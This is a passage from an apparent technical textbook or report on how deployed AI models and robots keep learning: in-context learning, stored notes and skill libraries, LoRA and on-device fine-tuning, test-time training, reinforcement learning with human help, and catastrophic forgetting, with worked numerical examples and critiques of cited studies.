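In-context learning lets a robot use an invented word that its weights hold no information about. Suppose a user tells the robot that a "blicket" is a red cup, and later asks it to fetch the blicket. When the program reaches the second "blicket", the query closely matches keys from the definition, and the values stored with those keys bring "red cup" into the calculation.

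The program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. The weights determine how the program computes and uses keys and values, and the cache holds those computed from the current input.

### When attention equals a training step

In a very simple network, attention gives exactly the same prediction as one step of training. Take some example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model that predicts w × x, with w starting at 0. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

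L = ½ Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which equals −Σyᵢxᵢ when w is 0. One step with learning rate η therefore gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

wx = ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Linear attention leaves out softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score. If each key is xᵢ, each value is yᵢ and the query is x, the output is Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x). The fixed weights can supply the factor η, which makes the two formulas identical.

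With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), η = 0.2 and a query of 3, the training step has a gradient of −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. This moves the weight from 0 to 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention computes scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, then outputs 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Both give the right answer for the rule "double the input", but attention recomputes the effect from the examples each time instead of storing the learned weight of 2.

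This equivalence comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022). They average the errors instead of adding them, which only rescales η. To test whether training would lead a network to this solution, they trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of small regression problems, each with a new hidden rule and most often ten examples. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions almost matched those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand.

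The learning rate in such a network is fixed, which limits the examples it can learn from. If the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), the same η of 0.2 would give w = 0.2 × (8 + 32) = 8, and the prediction for an input of 3 would be 24 instead of 6. In the experiments, errors also grew quickly when the inputs were larger than those used in training.

The result does not show that large language models learn this way. Their attention includes softmax. In the example, softmax would give the second pair 95% of the weight and produce an output of about 3.9. On its own, a softmax layer can only average the stored values, so it could never output 6. When von Oswald and colleagues added softmax and other standard components, the match with gradient descent was worse. They limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

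Tests on a larger model also give reason to doubt that in-context learning works by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that examples in the prompt changed the output probabilities of LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, differently from gradient descent on the same task. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour method, which answers by finding the most similar examples.

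Other researchers look for the parts of the network responsible for this adaptation. An induction head is an attention unit that finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it. A function-vector head passes on a compact representation of the task. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads when learning from a few examples, according to *When Context Sticks* (2026). The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still calls the mechanism an open question.

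### Notes, retrieval and stored skills

In-context learning lasts beyond a session only if the operator saves information and puts it back into the input later. The banking agent described earlier did this with short written rules. A system with thousands of notes can't include them all, so it retrieves only a few. One common method uses a second network to turn each note into a list of numbers, so that notes on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then converts the current question in the same way and adds the notes with the most similar lists to the input.

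A system can also store skills in a form that a program can run, such as code or a recorded arm movement. These suit robots better than text for some purposes, because a written note such as "grip it a little further left" leaves out the exact distance and angle.

| Stored item | After a restart | What can use a copy of it |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Lost unless the operator saves it | A machine with the same weights and compatible software |
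| Text notes | Kept | Almost any language model |
| Recorded movements | Kept | A robot with a similar body and compatible sensing |

None of these items is in the weights file. Suppose two hospital robots have identical weights, but robot A has spent a month making notes and robot B is new. Copying A's weights to B would change nothing, because B already has them. B lacks A's database of notes, which is easy to copy. Ten thousand notes of about 1,200 bytes each take up 12 MB, and a household connection of 100 megabits per second could send them in about a second.

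The copied notes may not be true where B works. If B is in a different hospital, A's note about the linen cupboard will lead it to the wrong room. Notes about patients may also be private. An operator therefore has to sort the notes before sharing them, whereas weights can be copied without sorting by location. B must also use the same retrieval network as A, or recompute the list of numbers for every note, because two networks will produce different lists for the same note.

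### Robots that estimate their own bodies

A robot can use its recent movements to estimate how its body is behaving. In the motor example, the correct figure was 5 turns per centimetre. Suppose a worn gear now makes 10 turns move the arm only 1.8 cm. A fixed program can divide 10 by 1.8 to get a new estimate of 5.56 turns per centimetre, then order 16.7 turns for a 3 cm movement. The program adapts by updating its estimate with the same rule each time. Policies can learn far more complicated rules of this kind if developers train them in randomly varied simulations like those described earlier.

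OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an early success, trained a policy in a simulation that gradually widened the range of cube sizes, friction and other conditions. The policy's network had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers updated at every step. Erasing this memory during a simulated run made the hand slower at turning the cube, but it then recovered, so the memory evidently held useful information about the current conditions. The real hand was less reliable and finished a fully scrambled cube in 2 of 10 trials.

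*RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used a separate network to estimate the robot's conditions. In simulation, a walking policy received eight numbers that summarised the true friction, load and other conditions, and a second network learned to predict those numbers from the last half second of joint readings and commands. On a real four-legged robot, where the true conditions were unknown, the policy used the second network's estimate instead. The second network updated this estimate about ten times a second, while the walking policy ran 100 times a second.

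In 2025, the Pittsburgh company Skild AI claimed to have extended this approach to robots with very different bodies. It said it had trained a single network on 100,000 simulated robots, and that the network could adjust to a jammed wheel or damaged leg without new training. Skild supported the claim mainly with its own videos, which can show that such recoveries happen but not how often.

These policies estimate conditions that matter to a task they already know. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from using a demonstration to learn what the task requires. A robot assembling parts may detect from contact that a joint is tight, but it needs a person to show it that the order of assembly has changed. One network can do both. To test whether a robot uses a demonstration, Huang and colleagues suggest changing only the demonstration and checking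 whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly.

### A skill memory that grows in the field

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its networks fixed but lets a robot add to a library of movements by itself. The system is designed for work such as clearing explosives, where a robot may have no connection to a server and little training data. One set of networks turns sensor readings into a three-dimensional map, another breaks the task into skills, and a third proposes actions.

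The library starts with one human demonstration per task. The software splits each demonstration into two to four skills. Each skill, or capsule, contains a movement, the positions of the objects involved and a code for the situation in which it applies. If the robot learned to grasp a cup and the cup is now 10 cm further left, the software shifts the whole movement 10 cm left. It can also rotate the movement, and it checks for collisions and joint limits before the arm moves.

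A robot saves a new capsule only if three conditions hold:

- The fixed policy is less confident than usual.
- The situation is near the edge of what an existing capsule covers.
- Sensors confirm that the movement succeeded, for example by measuring contact and force.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a capsule covers cups up to 10 cm from the original position. If the robot succeeds with a cup 9 cm away and saves that movement as a new capsule, the new capsule may cover cups up to 19 cm from the original position. The software merges similar capsules and deletes unused ones to stay within a fixed amount of memory.

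The system was tested on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle. The table gives their success rates before and after they faced a series of varied conditions and added capsules.

| What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Whole tasks on the five machines | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Ten longer missions | 70.3% | 80.5% |

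Singh and colleagues emphasise the gain of 13.9 points on single skills, but whole-task success rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points on each machine. Such a small rise is surprising because a task requires several skills. If a task had two independent skills, the gain in the first row would raise success from 55% to 77%. Singh and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because the figures measure different things, but this does not explain why the task gain is so small. They also give conflicting accounts of which test conditions they used for the first two rows.

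The comparison with other ways of adapting is less favourable to the new system than it looks. On the same five machines, π0 averaged 56.1% before adaptation and 50.5% after LoRA training on the varied conditions. An operator who saw that drop would keep the original π0, so its unadapted score is the more useful baseline. The memory system still beats that score by 12 points, but most of the lead existed before the robots began adding capsules, and the paper doesn't test the effect of the capsules separately from that of the system's own pretrained networks.

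The memory may work best combined with weight training. On long simulated tasks, a fixed model succeeded 51.2% of the time. Training with LoRA raised this to 64.7%, capsules alone to 70.9%, and both together to 74.3%. A similar comparison on a real arm gave 55.8%, 65.2%, 71.6% and 75.1%, in the same order. The capsules in these tests came from human demonstrations, and the robots did not add any.

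Six of the ten people who wrote the paper work for Skylark Labs, the company whose private dataset it uses. The paper reports no independent replication, no confidence intervals, and no measurements of how long a robot takes to save a capsule. The researchers tested only in simulation whether old skills survived, and there adding capsules lowered scores on those skills by half a point on average. They acknowledge that a robot could save and reuse a bad movement, but they have not measured how often this happens.

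### When notes are enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a Berkeley comparison of language models, examines which kinds of change a model can handle through its prompt and which require new weights. It tests eight methods, including two that edit the prompt and several that train the weights. The researchers conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of their settings, but the evidence is stronger for some settings than for others.

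Notes worked best for procedures in a stable environment. One test used chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook, which the system revised after earlier attempts, raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model failed every three-step chain before training. Training it on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate to 40.0%, though it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Because the methods used models of different sizes, these results don't show which method is better. They do suggest that notes can improve a model's performance on tasks it can already do some of the time, and that training can teach it tasks it couldn't do before.

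For facts that change, the results are harder to interpret. The researchers used edits to Wikipedia, such as a new twin town listed for a city, and also asked about facts that had stayed the same. Rewriting the prompt gave the highest scores on changed facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. In a version of the test without formatting-only edits, most methods learned almost nothing. Two methods that trained on the model's own attempts scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

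None of the eight methods looked up the current Wikipedia article when asked a question, although an operator with a search tool would normally do that. The test therefore shows how hard it is to store new facts in a prompt or in weights, but not whether either is necessary.

The best case for changing weights was a task with weak patterns spread over many examples. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise in the next 30 days. Prompt rewriting produced general advice about financial analysis and did worse on later years. The method that had done best on the three unrelated tasks, which uses the model's previous version as teacher, was about 62% accurate on later years. But each year had only 50 test reports, and if the 62% comes from a single year, guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

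As described earlier, rewriting the prompt for biology undid the gain on finance. An operator who knows which task comes next could avoid this loss by saving a separate prompt for each task and switching between them. This would not help if the system could not tell the tasks apart, or if a new task required combining what it had learned from several of them. The comparison also used a fairly small model without extended reasoning for most tests, and a larger one might make better use of its notes.

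### Length, cost and missing skills

The KV cache limits how much context a model can use at once. Qwen3-8B, the model in most of the Berkeley tests, stores 73,728 numbers for each token, or about 147 kilobytes at 16 bits. A context of 100,000 tokens would need 14.7 GB, nearly as much as the model's 16 GB of weights. Robots can reach that length quickly because images take up many tokens. π0.5 processes 968 tokens per call, so a robot that kept every token at three calls a second would reach 100,000 in 34 seconds.

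Robots therefore have to discard or summarise most of what they see, often before it is clear what will matter. One of the Berkeley methods, Cartridges, compresses a large collection of text into a trained cache 2,048 tokens long, which the model loads before each question. This saved space but did little to help the model learn new tasks.

The model also uses computing power every time it reads a note. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference, so reading a note in three sessions takes about as much as one training pass over the same text. A single pass might not teach the model the note's contents, and the operator can save the note's keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Still, training the weights may take less computation for knowledge that the model needs thousands of times a day.

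More memory cannot give a robot a skill that its weights and stored movements lack. A packing robot that can already grasp every part may need only one demonstration to learn a new packing order. But if its policy has never learned to handle cloth, a note explaining how to fold a shirt won't give it the finger movements it needs. The capsule system has the same problem, because shifting and rotating a recorded movement works poorly for objects that change shape.

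Memory also fails if the fixed networks cannot detect the difference that matters. A robot whose perception network gives a full cup and an empty cup the same code will retrieve the same movement for both, however many spills it has recorded. To fix that, someone has to add another sensor or train the network to tell the two cups apart.

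## Changing the weights of a deployed copy

To make a copy learn something lasting without notes or stored movements, an operator has to change its weights. The methods differ in how many numbers they change, which affects how much memory they need and how large a file they produce. All of them can damage skills the copy already has (see the next section).

### Training every weight

Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on new examples and can change every weight. At the earlier count of 16 bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB of memory for this, plus room for activations. Each training run produces a new 14 GB file, so a hospital group that trained a separate version for each of ten hospitals would store 140 GB. Each version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight language model, would take up 350 GB at 16 bits. *LoRA* (2021) calls deploying a separate fine-tuned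 version for every task "prohibitively expensive".

In return, full fine-tuning can change any part of the model's behaviour. The policy in *π*0.6* learned this way from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts, with labels marking the actions that its value network rated better than expected. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated rounds of this training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time, on work such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

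### LoRA: a small addition to fixed weights

LoRA leaves a table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A. Wherever the original model used W, the adapted one uses

W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of new weights as the rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. Here that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% of the number in W.

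Training fewer numbers limits the changes that training can make. For example, suppose a 3 × 3 table is changed at rank 1, where B is the column (2, 1, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). The rows of BA are then (0.2, 0, 0.6), (0.1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine changes, but training cannot choose the nine independently because every row is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more freedom.

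Despite the restriction, the language models adapted in *LoRA*, including GPT-3, did as well as fully fine-tuned ones or better. The method can cut the number of weights trained in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed for training by only a factor of 3, because the chips still have to hold the fixed weights and the activations.

LoRA saves even less computation. It skips calculating gradients for the fixed weights, which removes about a third of the operations in a full training step, but the program still has to pass the error back through those weights.

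If an operator adapts all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model at this 0.8% ratio, the adapter has about 55 million weights and takes 110 MB. The hospital group could store ten adapters and one copy of the original in about 15 GB. It could also add BA to W before installation, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. But a separate adapter is easier to withdraw, because removing it restores the original model exactly. This is useful because training can make a policy worse, as when LoRA lowered π0's success rate in the field-adaptation tests described earlier.

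### Training an adapter on a phone

Rounding the fixed weights to 4 bits while keeping the adapter at higher precision reduces memory further. For the 7-billion-weight model, the fixed weights then take 3.5 GB, and training the adapter at 16 bytes per adapter weight takes another 0.9 GB, not counting activations.

A phone can now complete whole training runs of this kind. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained adapters for SmolLM3-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, on an iPhone 17 Pro. In the main test, the model learned to predict from the text of a review how many stars a particular user would give the product.

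Activations used much of the memory. The phone's operating system, iOS, stopped training whenever the app needed more than about 6 GB. Recalculating activations instead of storing them kept peak memory at 4.1 GB for texts of 1,024 tokens. Without this, iOS stopped the program at 512 tokens. An 8-billion-weight model could train on texts of 256 tokens at most, and only 0.3% of the reviews were that short.

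Three passes over one user's 405 reviews took 1.74 hours on the phone and used 47% of a battery charge. With 987 reviews, a full charge ran out after 55% of the steps, but the same run finished in 7.2 hours with the phone plugged in. Training slowed by about half as the phone heated up, mostly within minutes. Pauses between steps cooled the phone but made the whole run slower.

The fixed model accounted for more than 90% of the time in each step. Apple's machine-learning library, MLX, contained a fast routine for passing errors back through 4-bit weights, but it had faults and the library never called it. Geyko and colleagues repaired the routine, which made training 1.47 times as fast and cut energy use by a third. Nine of the ten other packages they examined had no fast routine for this calculation, because their developers had built them mainly for inference.

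The phone's hardware could in principle do this work while charging overnight, but iOS prevents this because it lets apps on this model use the graphics chip only while they are open on the screen.

The adapters trained on the phone worked about as well as those trained on a server. In a test of how 100 users tagged films, training on each user's own history raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6% on the phone, and from 36.1% to 48.8% on the server. Training on the phone took a median of 3 minutes. On the server, an adapter trained on another user's history raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from training on the user's own history.

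But few users gained this much. Users with long histories supplied more of the test questions, and when every user counted equally, the average gain on the phone was only 2.7 points. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. On the other six tasks, which the researchers tested only on a server, gains were small and some scores fell slightly.

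Phones also have neural processing units, or NPUs, which run networks efficiently but usually support only inference. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote routines that let the NPUs in Qualcomm Snapdragon phones also pass errors back through the fixed weights. The phone's ordinary processor trains the adapter. The routines reuse the weights already loaded for inference, so the phone does not need a second, rearranged copy.

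### Estimating the gradient without a backward pass

Zeroth-order training uses only inference. It estimates the gradient by running the model twice with slightly different weights:

g ≈ [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)]/(2ε) · z

Here θ stands for all the weights, z contains a random number for each weight, ε is a small step and L is the loss. In the motor example, the weight was 3, the input 2 and the right answer 10. With ε = 0.1 and z = 1, the losses are (6.2 − 10)² = 14.44 and (5.8 − 10)² = 17.64. Dividing their difference, −3.2, by 0.2 gives −16, the same gradient as before.

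With more weights, the estimate is noisy. Suppose the model has a second weight that does not affect the loss, so the true gradient is (−16, 0). If z is (1, 1), the estimate is (−16, −16), and if z is (1, −1), it is (−16, 16). In both cases, the second weight changes when it should stay the same. These errors cancel out on average, but this takes very many steps in a model with billions of weights.

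The program saves memory because it can discard activations as it goes and needs no optimizer state. It can also recreate z from a short random seed instead of storing it. By contrast, *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) notes that ordinary training limits even a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory to models of about 3 billion weights.

The table compares the methods for a model with 7 billion weights. The memory figures leave out activations, which take up much more memory in the first three methods than in the last. Recalculating activations instead of storing them would add one more inference pass to each of those three.

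| Method | Weights trained | Memory | Computation per step, compared with inference | File to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 112 GB | 3 times | 14 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit model | 55 million | 15 GB | 2 times | 0.1 GB |
| LoRA, 4-bit model | 55 million | 4.4 GB | 2 times | 0.1 GB |
| Zeroth-order, all weights | 7 billion | 14 GB | 2 times | 14 GB |

A zeroth-order step therefore takes no less computation than a LoRA step with a backward pass. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) compares the two methods on language models of up to 4 billion weights, using LoRA in both cases, and finds that training with a backward pass improves the models much faster per step. Zeroth-order training makes most sense where memory is very short or the chip's software supports only inference.

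Researchers trained networks on far smaller devices before they tried language models on phones. In 2022, a group at MIT trained an image-recognition network on a microcontroller with 256 KB of memory, the kind of chip found in household appliances. They updated only selected parts of the network and skipped the backward calculations the other parts needed. PockEngine, a later system from the same group, also leaves out some of the backward calculations.

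The same idea helps on phones. When Geyko and colleagues put adapters in only the last 18 of the model's 36 blocks of layers, the error no longer travelled back through the first 18. Each training step took about 60% as long, and in a server test the adapters kept 88% of the overall gain in accuracy.

### Why coarse weights resist small changes

An update can be too small for the weight's storage format to record, as happened with the 4-bit motor weight. Suppose the format has levels 0.01 apart, a weight is 0.03, and a training step would raise it by 0.00001. The new value, 0.03001, rounds back to 0.03. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 0.04, but if the program rounds after each one, the weight stays at 0.03.

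Sixteen-bit weights can have this problem too. In BF16, adding 0.00001 to a weight of 1.0 leaves it unchanged, because the update is far smaller than the gap to the next value BF16 can represent.

The usual solution is to collect the updates in a 32-bit master copy, as in quantization-aware training. After about 500 updates, the master weight passes 0.035 and the rounded weight changes from 0.03 to 0.04. But the master copy takes eight times as much memory as 4-bit weights.

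Random rounding, usually called stochastic rounding, needs no master copy. The value 0.03001 is one thousandth of the way from 0.03 to 0.04, so the program rounds it up with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and down otherwise. After a thousand updates, the expected weight is 0.04, the correct value, but any single weight has a 37% chance of not having moved and a 26% chance of having moved at least two levels. Across many weights these errors partly cancel out, but they add noise to training.

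An adapter avoids the problem by storing the change separately. The 4-bit weight stays at 0.03, and the adapter holds numbers close to zero, where 16-bit formats have much finer steps. BF16 can store 0.00001 with an error of less than 1%. The model calculates with the sum of the 4-bit weight and the adapter's change.

This works only while the adapter stays separate from the weights. If an operator merges the two and rounds the result to 4 bits again, small changes can vanish, just as rounding can undo unlearning. Geyko and colleagues trained a shared adapter on the general task and merged it into the weights before rounding, but they kept each user's own adapter separate.

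### Models that train part of themselves during use

The methods described so far require someone to start a training run. In test-time training, the model's own program updates a small part of the network as the model reads its input.

The earlier example of attention used the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a hidden rule, "double the input". Attention stores both pairs and uses them to answer each new question. A test-time training layer could instead hold one weight, starting at 0, and train it on each pair as it arrives. With a learning rate of 0.2 and half the squared error as the loss, the first pair moves the weight to 0.4 and the second moves it to 1.68. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 5.04, and the right answer is 6. More examples would bring the weight closer to 2. After ten thousand pairs, attention has to store ten thousand keys and values, while this layer still stores one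 number. The layer saves memory but may lose details of individual examples.

Such learning is usually temporary. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears with the context. Their own proposal, developed mainly at Google, aims to make some of this learning last longer.

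Nested Learning starts from the observation that a transformer learns at two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every new token, while the weights in the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. The paper adds speeds in between by giving each feed-forward block its own update schedule. One block might add up its gradients and update its weights every 100 tokens, another every 10,000 and another every million. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while the slow blocks change less and so may still hold knowledge that a fast block has lost.

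Their model, Hope, places a second kind of self-training module before this chain of blocks. As Hope reads, it also changes the parts that compute keys and values and the part that sets the learning rate. For text, the training signal can be the next token, so nobody has to label examples. The model therefore learns from everything it reads, including text that contains mistakes.

To test the idea on existing models, Behrouz and colleagues took versions of Llama with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, gave their feed-forward blocks different update schedules, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort short texts into a growing set of categories, such as 77 kinds of customer request to a bank. On all three datasets, the converted models were more accurate than the other continual-learning methods. They also beat ordinary Llama models that had the same extra training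 but learned the categories only from their context.

These results show that the approach can work on language models of moderate size, but sorting short texts is much simpler than a robot's work. Converting a model also takes a lot of computation. Assuming 6 operations per weight per token, the extra training of the 8-billion-weight model took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 80 times the earlier estimate for fine-tuning π0.5. A robot's operator would therefore be more likely to install a model that a developer had already converted. The design also affects whether the model keeps what it learns. In one version of Nested Learning, the faster blocks return to their starting values when their context ends.

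### Practice on a single robot

Robots can also improve a policy through trial and error on the task itself. Luo, Xu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). HIL-SERL trains a small policy for one task at a time, starting with an already trained image-recognition network.

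A person first operates the robot by hand for about five minutes to produce examples of success and failure. These examples train a network that outputs a reward of 1 when camera images show success and 0 otherwise. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the person takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck. One program runs the robot while another trains the policy on equal amounts of data from demonstrations and practice, and regularly sends the first program the updated weights.

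The training uses two networks. The actor chooses movements, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. For each recorded step, the critic learns to match

reward + γ × (its own estimate for the next step)

where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.61, and one 100 steps away is worth 0.37. The actor learns to choose movements with high estimates, so it learns to finish quickly as well as to succeed.

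The table shows some of the results. For the first four tasks, the comparison policy learned by imitation from a similar amount of human help, and for the last task it learned from 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Hours of training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% |
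| Fitting a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |

Each policy had 100 test trials, so a policy with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The robot also finished its tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation.

Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks in this test. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it always flipped an object in a pan, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled the car dashboard.

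HIL-SERL does not use a large pretrained model. Xu and colleagues combined the two approaches in RLT, which keeps a VLA fixed and trains a small actor and critic on top of it. The VLA was Physical Intelligence's π0.6, a successor to π0.5.

For each task, the researchers first fine-tuned the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. They also trained an extra network to compress the VLA's internal calculations into a short list of numbers, the RL token, from which a decoder could reconstruct the originals. They then fixed all of these weights. During practice, the VLA proposes a movement, and the actor uses the RL token and the robot's joint readings to edit it. The actor's loss is

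−Q(a) + β × (distance between a and the VLA's proposal)²

where a is the edited movement and Q is the critic's estimate. A large β keeps the actor close to the VLA. When the researchers set β to 0, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the method. The opposite danger is that the actor simply copies the VLA, so during training the program hides the proposal from it half the time.

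RLT practised only the hardest few seconds of each task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, where it raised success from 20% to 65%. The original VLA policy was already reliable at the easier task of plugging in an Ethernet cable, but training cut the median attempt from 4.6 seconds to 1.3. People operating the robot by hand took 2.9 seconds. The trained robot sometimes wiggled the connector while pressing it in, which nobody had demonstrated.

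The Ethernet training took two hours in total, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). The robot practised for only 15 minutes of that, and resetting the task and other overhead took up the rest. Other tasks needed up to five hours of robot data. RLT learned quickly, but under the supervision of a person who judged every attempt, corrected some of them and decided when to switch from the VLA to the small actor.

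In the same study, HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task. It chose one movement at a time, and this robot needed 50 a second instead of the 10 in the original system. Five seconds of work therefore took 250 decisions, and the critic had to connect a reward at the end with all of them. RLT chose ten movements at once, so it needed only 25 decisions. The robot also lacked the limits on its working area that had narrowed HIL-SERL's search in the original system. HIL-SERL's perfect scores therefore depend partly on how engineers set up the robot.

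Later methods keep the same basic approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and relies on human corrections during practice. *eRLT* (2026) changes which of the VLA's internal calculations the small networks receive. A well-chosen subset of these calculations can work better than the full set, but the best subset varies by task. The 96-robot study in a later section uses RLT as a baseline.

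### What has run on the device itself

The clearest evidence of a large model training on a portable device comes from phones. The iPhone experiments trained an adapter for a 3-billion-weight language model entirely without a server, and developers have also run zeroth-order training on phones. But the film-tagging model had already been trained for its general task on a server, so the training on the phone only had to fit it to the user's preferences. For robots, the NanoVLA result described earlier suggests that a small policy can be fine-tuned on a weak onboard computer.

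The reinforcement learning experiments are harder to classify. HIL-SERL did all its computing on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that can draw 450 watts. This is more than three times the maximum for a Jetson Thor, which is acceptable beside an arm bolted to a table but not inside a walking robot. Physical Intelligence says that RLT's small networks trained "directly on the robot", with hundreds of updates a second. It does not say what hardware ran the much larger fixed VLA, which the robot also needs during practice.

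Neither experiment changed the weights of a large VLA on the robot itself. The earlier estimate for π0.5 on a Thor suggests that this is possible, but such models are usually trained on a server. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune the company's models and use them on their own robots. The service runs the models in the cloud, so a robot that relies on it needs a connection both to act and to learn.

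## What a copy loses when it keeps learning

A copied model may get worse at its old tasks when it is trained on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still affects large models. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks.

Suppose a robot calculates how hard to grip a cup, in newtons, as

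grip = w₁ + w₂ × wet

where "wet" is 1 for a wet cup and 0 for a dry one. The robot has learned to hold dry paper cups with 4 newtons, so w₁ is 4. It has never held a wet cup, so w₂ is still 0. An engineer now trains it on a wet cup, which is slippery and needs 8 newtons. The network predicts 4, so the gradient is 2 × (4 − 8) × 1 = −8 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.25, each weight rises by 2, to 6 and 2. The grip on wet cups is now 6 + 2 = 8 newtons, as it should be, but the grip on dry cups has risen to 6 and may crush them.

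The new examples included no dry cups, so the loss did not reflect the damage. Yet the network could have learned to do both tasks, because weights of 4 and 4 would give the right grip on both cups. Most remedies for forgetting are meant to steer training towards weights like these.

### Three small models, three tasks

An adapter can also forget if an operator keeps training it, because the same added weights then serve several tasks. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that researchers have observed forgetting with LoRA as well as full fine-tuning.

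*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) tested this on three language models small enough for a laptop. Each model learned to judge whether central-bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, then to answer school science questions, then to solve arithmetic problems. Each trained on 500 examples per task, using one adapter throughout. The table gives the average accuracy on all three tasks at each stage. The scores before training are calculated from the paper's reported gains.

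| Model | Before training | After central-bank texts | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% |

Gemma forgot the most. After it was trained on science, its accuracy at labeling central-bank statements fell from 54.7% to 31.0%, about what random guessing among the three labels would give. Llama lost 2 points on the same test, and Qwen lost nothing.

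The arithmetic stage made all three models worse at arithmetic itself, by 11 to 21 points. The training answers gave only the final number, which may have taught the models to skip the intermediate steps. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, Gemma still finished last and Qwen first.

The researchers also measured how far each model's outputs had drifted from the original's on a fixed set of questions, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. Greater drift went with lower accuracy in the original order (a correlation of −0.85), but only weakly in the reverse order (−0.29), so drift is not yet a reliable sign of lower accuracy. The study also used only three tasks and one training recipe, which is not enough to show which models forget least in general.

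### Protecting old skills

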